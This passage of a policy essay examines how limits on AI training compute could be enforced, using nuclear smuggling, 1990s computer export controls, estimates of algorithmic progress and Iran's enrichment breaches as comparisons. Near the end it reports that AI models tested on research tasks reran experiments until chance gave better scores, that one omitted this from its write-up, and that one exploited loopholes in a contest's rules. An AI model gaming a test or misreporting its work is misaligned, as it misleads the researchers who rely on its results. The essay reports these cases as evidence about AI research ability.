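American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated the network by then. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004, after the network had operated for more than fifteen years.

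Libya still lacked most of the rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders that are the hardest part of a centrifuge to make. Centrifuges don't work without them, so controls on rotors delayed Libya's program even after thousands of easier parts had arrived. A smuggled AI server, by contrast, arrives complete and works once it is plugged in.

Malaysia passed a law on sensitive exports in 2010, partly because of the Khan affair. It now uses the same law to require permits for AI chips.

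### What makes smuggling grow

The price gap drives ordinary smuggling, and policy largely determines the size of that gap. The EU's sharp cut in refrigerant quotas in 2018 created a much larger gap than a gradual cut would have. Smuggled chips have sold for about 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, a smaller markup than on refrigerants, but chips are far more expensive. The gap can also shrink. Demand on China's gray market seemed to fall when Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025. The price gap doesn't fully explain the Khan network, because Libya was paying for something that nobody would lawfully sell it at any price. Someone determined to train a forbidden model would be in the same position.

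Chips are also small for their value. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs around $200,000 from the maker. A smuggler can make $100,000 to $200,000 on it, or roughly $800 to $1,500 per kilogram, compared with about $12 per kilogram for evading the American tax on CFC-12. All the chips that Epoch AI thinks reached China in two years, packed eight to a server, would weigh some 7,600 tons, less than the CFCs smuggled in a single year. Searching more containers is therefore a poor way to stop chip smuggling, and serial numbers are a better one.

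Smugglers can pass off a banned product as a lawful one that looks the same, as they did with CFCs sold as recycled. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for licensed H200 sales to China. An H200 in a Chinese data center used to be evidence of a violation, but an investigator now has to establish whether that chip was sold under a license. The change may still reduce smuggling overall if licensed chips are plentiful enough to bring the price down, but China's own import limits have so far prevented that.

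Goods also move through countries that earn money from the trade and bear little of the harm. Khan used Dubai and Malaysia, and chip smugglers now use Southeast Asia. American pressure has changed Malaysia's behavior and somewhat hurt its data center industry. But smugglers can move to another port faster than a government can write an export law. The new licensing requirement names five countries, and its success will depend partly on what happens in countries it doesn't name.

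How much leakage a limit can tolerate depends on its purpose. The United States wants to stay ahead of China, and by that standard the controls have partly worked. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling has narrowed that lead but not closed it. A ban on dangerous training runs can tolerate much less leakage. If the 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October held eight H100s each, as such servers usually do, that one shipment could have reached the MIRI draft's ceiling in just over three months.

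## Revising the limit: export controls on computers from 1990 to 2006

A limit can lose its effect, even without smuggling, when ordinary products exceed it. This happened repeatedly to the US limit on the performance of exported computers. Between 1991 and 2002 the government raised the limit from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), nearly a thousandfold, and in 2006 it replaced the unit of measurement.

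### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. To score a computer, an exporter took each processor's maximum arithmetic speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers, and combined the results. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. The score depended only on the hardware, so officials didn't need to know what the buyer would run.

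From 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of about ten machines listed by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that decisions were arbitrary, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the US government. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a numerical limit.

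| Date | Limit, MTOPS | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 2 years 8 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 year 11 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 3 years 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

The first two figures defined a "supercomputer", which a buyer could often get only by accepting safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance. The later figures are the levels above which a civilian buyer in China, Russia, India or some fifty other countries needed a license. Military buyers in those countries had a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government merged the two limits in August 2000. Countries that the US government was less concerned about had higher limits, such as the 45,000 MTOPS in the Bureau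 of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

Faster ordinary computers prompted these changes. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made workstations for engineers and film studios, told President Clinton that her company's products now exceeded the supercomputer threshold. American negotiators asked Japan for a threshold of 2,000 and got 1,500, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put into force. The 1996 increase followed the spread of servers that combined dozens of workstation processors, such as Silicon Graphics's Challenge (up to 36) and Cray's CS6400 (up to 64). By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple ran an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

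In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and manufacturers expected one scoring 6,100 within months. A server with four of those would score about 24,000. Officials also expected eight-processor machines scoring 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the score of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

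Some limits lagged behind improvements in computer speed. In 2006 a separate anti-terrorism control still started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a processor from 1985.

### The gap that a limit needs

Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit on computers makes sense only if some dangerous uses need a powerful computer, some hostile countries can pursue those uses, and governments can control the computers. The researchers then tried to quantify these premises.

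The lower bound of controllability is the performance of the most powerful computer that is too common to control. Goodman and colleagues judged whether a machine could be controlled from its size, age and price, how many had been sold, whether dealers handled it and how easily its owner could upgrade it. By most of these measures, the Challenge was hard to control. A buyer could get a small version that fell below the performance limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when a second-hand market had developed.

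To find the upper bound, they asked the people who ran military applications what the least powerful computer was that would do the job. One group of uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts. A useful limit had to fall between the lower bound and the next group of dangerous uses above it.

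| Year | Lower bound, MTOPS | Next group of dangerous uses | Room for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | Over 16,000 | Only scattered uses | Depends on those uses |

The range in which a limit could be set was about as wide in 1997 as in 1996, but only because ordinary machines had passed the level of computing power where the first group of uses began, and the government had given up trying to prevent those uses. Many others could already no longer be prevented in 1995. A large share of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that nobody could any longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon.

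*Building on the Basics* recommended a review at least once a year. It strongly influenced the changes Clinton announced in October 1995, but the government then left the 7,000 limit unchanged for three and a half years. If the forecast was right, exporters spent about two of those years applying for licenses to sell machines that were already uncontrollable. The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer (1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It was getting hard to find a use that was very dangerous, within a hostile country's reach and still dependent on a controllable computer.

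### What the auditors found

After the 1996 change, computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which is difficult in China and Russia. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

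GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the evidence behind the new limits. The Stanford team had given no firm test for when a computer became uncontrollable. For example, its estimates of how many units it takes for a manufacturer to lose track of them ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also had not estimated what better control would cost or assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines, because the government had not collected the information. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when the study they relied on put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000.

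GAO also found that foreign manufacturers were not selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries without restrictions. This doesn't refute Goodman and colleagues, who worried about American machines leaking through dealers and resale. But it does show that calling computers "uncontrollable" was a judgment about how much effort the government would make to control them. When GAO asked the agencies for evidence that anyone had secretly upgraded exported machines past the limit, they had none.

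Congress had passed a law requiring the president to justify each increase in the limit. The justification had to cover the availability abroad of computers up to the new limit, all their potential military uses, and the effect of the increase on national security. The justification for the August 2000 increase covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of these computers.

To justify raising the limit to 190,000, the White House told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one (*Export Controls*, 2002). The claim had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase, and senior Commerce officials said the department lacked the resources to check it formally. In 2001, exporters had applied for only 16 licenses at or above the old limit of 85,000, and officials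 had approved 15, so the old limit was not costing the industry many sales.

Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's needs. In terms of the Stanford test, the government was raising the limit along with the lower bound without checking how many dangerous uses fell below it.

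The auditors were right that the analysis was missing, but the increase was probably only a little early. In December 2002 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls, agreed on the same figure, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) set the general American control level at that figure. Officials again set a limit to fit existing products in January 2026, when they made H200 sales to China possible.

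### Clusters of ordinary machines

A limit on each computer also fails if buyers can link several permitted ones. By 1999 engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. GAO called the control system "ineffective" for this reason. India had already learned to build parallel machines from commercial processors. It had been allowed a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but under conditions that kept most of its scientists away from it.

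In 1995 the network links in a cluster were ten to a hundred times slower than the connections inside an integrated machine. A cluster could still do well on a job that splits into independent parts, such as analyzing many images, but it often did badly on a weather forecast, where each part of the calculation constantly depends on results from neighboring parts. Experts at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

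The State and Defense Departments disagreed over these drawbacks. The State Department defended the 2002 increase by saying that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single machine. Each was right about some uses, but a single numerical limit could not distinguish those uses from others.

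GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the controls. One was to count processors instead of operations, so that officials would not have to change the limit each time processors got faster. Others would have tied the limit to the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, or rated each machine at the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it. Most of the twelve would not have controlled clusters, because buyers could assemble them from parts that needed no license.

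In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that cheap processors now had extra instructions for the short numbers used in sound and video, and that these could double the processors' apparent scientific power. The new measure counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second, and multiplied the count by a weight. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were common in specialized supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others.

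The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and a machine built from ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion, so the rule was three times as strict for vector machines, which officials still thought they could control. Officials chose the level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already on the list of the world's fastest computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again in 2016.

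This measure suited weapons simulation, which needs 64-bit numbers, but it would be useless for AI, which mostly uses shorter ones. Nvidia's H20 chip does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only about one trillion 64-bit operations, so with a weight of 0.3 it would fall under the 2006 limit.

A cap on training compute avoids the clustering problem in principle, because it counts the combined work of all the chips in a run, wherever they are. Clustering still makes the cap harder to enforce, because faster network links have removed much of the disadvantage that clusters had in 1995 and make it easier to spread a run over many small sites.

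### Why an AI limit would have to fall

The same test applies to a limit on training compute. The lower bound is the amount of compute that people can assemble unnoticed, and the upper bound is the amount that a dangerous capability needs. The gap between them narrows as chips get faster and cheaper, which raises the lower bound, as happened in the 1990s. It also narrows as algorithms improve, because a dangerous capability then needs less compute.

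Goodman and colleagues wrote that better algorithms and software gradually reduced the computing power needed for a given military problem, but they expected this to happen more slowly than hardware improved. In AI, algorithmic progress is fast enough to matter at least as much as hardware progress.

Suppose that people can secretly assemble enough chips for 10^23 FLOP and that a dangerous capability needs 10^25, a hundredfold gap. If the compute available in secret doubles every two years, that change alone closes the gap in about 13 years. If the compute needed for the capability halves every year, that change alone closes it in 6.6 years. With both changes, the gap closes in 4.4 years. These rates are only illustrative, but the two effects multiply whatever the rates are.

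The two effects also require opposite revisions. When ordinary computers passed the old limit, officials had to raise it to avoid licensing common goods. When a dangerous capability comes to need less compute than an AI limit allows, officials have to lower the limit or they will no longer prevent that capability. They can lower it only as far as the lower bound, and once the capability needs less compute than that, no compute limit will prevent it.

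Officials would also be less likely to learn that an AI limit was out of date. Computer makers that lost sales to an outdated limit complained to Washington, and the increase to 190,000 began with a letter from the industry. No AI developer has a similar commercial reason to report that its new method makes the compute limit too high. A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *On the Gladstone Report* argues that regulators are very unlikely to lower such a threshold later, so they should set it substantially lower from the start.

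That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because governments repeatedly tightened the limits in the Montreal Protocol. But they agreed on most of those cuts years in advance, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Lawmakers could write a similar schedule of reductions into an AI limit, but they would need to forecast how fast algorithms will improve.

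## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

Anyone writing a schedule of reductions for an AI limit needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Common published estimates range from 3× to about 60× a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the lowest rate and in just over one year at the highest.

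### Two ways to measure the rate

A rate of 3× a year means developers can match last year's result with a third of last year's compute. Better training methods and data count toward this rate, but software that only keeps the chips busier does not, because it shortens a training run without reducing the number of operations. This distinction has mattered little lately, at least for small models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Nearly all the time saved between 2024 and 2026 came from using fewer operations, and everything else sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1.

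The simpler way to estimate the rate is to track the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability. Aaron Scher of MIRI did this for models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher matched each model's score on an index of ten standard tests, or benchmarks, with Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. For a given score, Scher listed every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate for that score.

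The median rate over twelve scores was 16× a year. The figure of 60× is an average over nine of them, with weights that Scher chose, and leaving out one score, 45, lowers that average from 57× to about 25×. The compute needed to score 45 or more fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. The trend line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusual amount of compute. Anthropic matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less, though nobody had made a huge algorithmic discovery in that week. The line stays very steep without Grok 3, but it rests on only six models.

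Scher's overall estimate is a more cautious 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. One reader called the method unreliable but agreed that 3× was too low, and forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

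The other approach fits an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

One estimate of algorithmic progress uses the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. The value of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that b was the same for all of them. It averaged 0.168 over three generations of Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who kept the old methods could match a year's improvement only by multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168),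 or about 6, so the estimated rate is 6× a year.

This calculation estimates k from just twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. A lower k means that extra compute helped less, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The full range of rates runs from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50×.

### What each estimate covers

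The figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for this halving time, or roughly 2× to 6× a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written for governments, uses the same range and cites a 2024 study.

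Officials who plan with the 2024 study's estimate should know that it covers only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and that its data stopped before developers began training models to reason. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and a critic has argued that correcting it could greatly lower the measured rate of progress.

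Prices offer a different kind of evidence. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For leading models, the price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips and some from competition, which reduced sellers' profits. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone may download and host. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then left about 3× a year. This figure measures the computation needed to run a model, whereas a limit on training compute depends on the computation needed to train one. The two often move together, since a smaller model takes less computation to train and to run, but the Qwen models show that they don't always.

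Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, which agrees closely with the 2024 study and the price data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) questions whether this agreement means much. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the 2024 study measured pretraining, the price data measured the cost of answers, and Amodei's figure was a guess.

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that progress across all stages of training cuts the compute a given capability needs by 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. His earlier estimates were lower mainly because they left out much of the progress in the later stages of training, where the first reasoning models alone brought a gain of about 10× on some tests. Ho says his best guess could change from day to day.

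| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Computation to run a model, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute of leading models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute that matches an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2× to 200× around an overall view of 20× |
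| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, judged from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Scher's definition is the closest to what a regulator needs. Once somebody has built a dangerous model with 10^26 FLOP, the regulator wants to know how soon others could match it with less compute, which Scher calls catch-up. Catch-up can be very fast, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the first model's answers. But if a hard limit prevented the first large run, developers below the limit would have no model to copy and would have to reach the capability through their own discoveries. The slower rates are a better guide to that case.

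### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that progress is steady and helps large and small models alike. The 2024 study implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that factor from individual improvements.

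They started with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. They replaced a single part of a small modern language model, such as the optimizer that adjusts the weights, with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most parts made a difference of less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7×, but changing everything at once gave only 7.9×, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team did not test, such as better datasets, raised the total to about 76×. That left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

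To find it, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer, which dates from 2017, replaced the LSTM and is the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so anyone who compares the two designs only on small models will badly underestimate it.

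Extending these curves to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction, when researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. That mistake also wasted more compute as models grew. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total, which works out at 2.1× a year.

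This changes what the older estimates mean. If developers adopt one new design and then increase their compute every year, their efficiency relative to the old design seems to improve every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a series of new algorithms. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary transformers.

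A developer restricted to 10^24 FLOP may hope to match a model that another developer trained with 10^26. Both already use transformers, so the large gain from their introduction in 2017 cannot help close the gap. The restricted developer needs new algorithmic improvements, and the historical rate of progress may overstate how quickly those will come.

The paper's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as the largest Llama 3.1. An earlier version of the paper projected results from experiments of up to 10^18 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's Ho described as extrapolating "heroically". Over that distance, a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one. LSTMs also haven't had the years of large-scale tuning that transformers have, and better tuning might shrink the difference.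 The main conclusion is more robust than the exact factors. When the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. But the data end in 2023, so the paper doesn't cover reasoning models.

### The case that better data did most of the work

The experiments also left out datasets, which some researchers think matter most. Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho summarizes, points out that developers used to train on raw web pages and now train on heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models for the tasks the developers care about. The leading developers spend billions on data of various kinds, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

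GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Their designs are recognizably similar, so if the gain is real, something besides design must explain its size.

Direct measurements show less impressive gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within 3× of one another in efficiency, while the best new one had a claimed gain of 10×. Some analyses still found fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on a stronger model's answers, which should have removed much of the effect of better data. Ho thinks data and scale both matter but is not fully convinced by either explanation. He notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data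 explains more easily than scale does.

The dispute matters because a compute cap would affect the two kinds of progress differently. A design that pays off only in enormous training runs is of little use to a developer barred from them, but better data helps at any size, and small developers can copy a good dataset once someone has assembled it. If Millidge is right, a cap would quickly become less effective even if it stopped everyone from training larger models.

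### How long a threshold would last

If a capability needs C(0) FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

The time until the compute a capability needs falls to some threshold T is therefore log(C(0)/T) / log(g). At 10× a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP takes log(100) / log(10), or 2 years. The table shows how long the compute needed would take to fall from 10^26 FLOP to each of three lower thresholds.

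| Yearly rate, g | Years to 10^25, the EU threshold | Years to 10^24, the MIRI draft's ban | Years to 10^22, where the draft requires approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50× | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Cutting the compute a capability needs from 10^24 to 10^22 takes as long as cutting it from 10^26 to 10^24, because the time depends only on the ratio. At Ho's best guess, a developer at the end of 2028 could reach the capability that takes 10^26 today without exceeding the treaty's ban, and by the end of 2030 could do so without asking for approval.

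The treaty's hardware limit would stay effective somewhat longer than its ban. Sixteen H100s can complete about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute a capability needs by 3× a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of those chips after 6.7 years. At 10× a year it would take 3.2 years, and at 60× it would take 1.8.

The cost of reaching a capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips improve too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If chip rental prices fall at the same pace, a training run that costs $110 million today would cost $1 million in 3.1 years with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, or in 1.7 years with 10×. Without cheaper chips, it would take 4.3 years at 3× or 2 years at 10×.

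Lawmakers could keep up with algorithmic progress by dividing the threshold by its estimated annual rate, but an error in that estimate compounds. If they planned for 3× a year and the true rate was 10×, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be 37 times too low and would catch many harmless models.

The calculation assumes the same rate of progress at every scale, but the LSTM experiments suggest that small training runs gain less from new methods. If the compute requirement fell by 10× a year down to 10^24 and by 3× a year after that, reaching 10^22 would take 6.2 years instead of four.

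The starting figure may also be too high. The first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than the capability requires, as xAI probably did with Grok 3. If the true requirement today is 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the limit fails a year earlier if the requirement falls 10× a year, and about two years earlier if it falls 3× a year.

The rate also varies by capability. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7 for the lowest. Developers also train for popular benchmarks, so a model may match an older one on tests and still be worse at real work. No one has published a rate for the skills that regulators fear, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and the compute needed for those skills could fall faster or slower than the average.

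Finally, the formula cannot hold forever. If the compute needed fell 10× a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would in ten years need only 10^16, which one H100 completes in about twenty seconds. Progress must slow before that point, but none of the estimates shows where.

### AI systems that do the research

The rate g could also rise, because developers now use their models to look for better training methods. If this works well, g will increase while lawmakers are still debating its earlier value.

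OpenAI and Anthropic report rapid change in how much AI research their models do. OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said humans make less than 10% of decisions about research direction, though it added in June that no model could yet design its own successor unaided. Both companies have products to sell, and the amount of work their models do is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes.

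Outside measurements of coding are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study in which the people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added a very large piece of work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. In a November report from the testing organization METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

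Writing code is only part of research, and the best test so far of whether models can do the whole job had a disappointing result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and had to think of ideas, run the experiments and write up the results.

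Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

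Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the original result even though the paper was probably in their training data, so the difficulty was in carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that in CRUX, a separate Princeton project, human authors graded research papers written by AI agents and rejected them.

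Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating this research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast. Their test used a single human discovery and measured what models do alone. A model that cannot run a project may still save a human researcher weeks. The budget of 3,000 hours is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP on H100s at half of peak performance, so a successful search of this size could fall below even the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

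Models do better when the goal is narrow and a computer can score the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy in the shortest time on one A100. Fable 5 was the strongest of the three models tested, both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in its rules. Much research on training efficiency also involves reaching a fixed target in less time, so it may speed up before other kinds of research.

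If AI doubled the pace of discovery, developers would make two years of progress in one, and g would become g². A rate of 3× a year would become 9×, and the hundredfold fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take 2.1 years instead of 4.2. A rate of 10× would become 100×, and the fall would take one year. In theory, millions of automated researchers working at once could speed up progress much more. Philip Trammell, in a July report listed by Epoch AI, argues that difficulty dividing up their work and combining the results could limit them. They would also need chips for their experiments.

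## Responding to a breach: Iran, the Montreal Protocol and export penalties

Someone will eventually exceed a limit, however carefully governments choose, measure and revise it. Iran began exceeding its enrichment limits in 2019, and the dispute led to sanctions and war. Russia missed its 1996 deadline for giving up CFCs, and other governments paid to close the factories that made them. When companies break American export rules, officials usually fine them and occasionally cut them off from American suppliers.

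### How Iran left its limits

For more than three years after the 2015 nuclear agreement (JCPOA) took effect, Iran kept its enrichment level and uranium stockpile within the caps. It also corrected small breaches. Twice in 2016, its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, exceeded the 130-ton limit by less than a ton, and Iran shipped 11 tons abroad after the second breach.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran's uranium within the limits. Iran waited a year while European governments tried and failed to protect its trade. It then abandoned the limits in steps that it called reversible. It exceeded the stockpile cap and began enriching uranium to 4.5% in July 2019, and dropped the cap on centrifuges in January 2020.

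Iran took its biggest steps after attacks on its nuclear program. Days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, its parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and a cut in inspections. The 20% enrichment began in January 2021. That April, two days after an explosion at Natanz, Iran announced it would enrich to 60%. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras that inspectors had installed under the JCPOA. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost its continuous record of Iran's centrifuge production and will never be able to restore it. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, and their quarterly reports show how the stockpile of enriched uranium grew. The JCPOA had allowed Iran about 203 kg, enriched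 to no more than 3.67%.

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Amount at up to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 149 kg | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | 0 |
| November 2022 | 3,674 kg | 62 kg |
| November 2024 | 6,604 kg | 182 kg |
| May 17, 2025 | 9,248 kg | 409 kg |
| June 13, 2025 | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

The sharp rise at the end came mostly from Fordow. In December 2024 Iran began feeding the advanced centrifuges there with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. The IAEA reported in May 2025 that this had raised the plant's output of 60% uranium to more than 34 kg a month. A first bomb needs about 42 kg of this, so Fordow was producing that much every five or six weeks.

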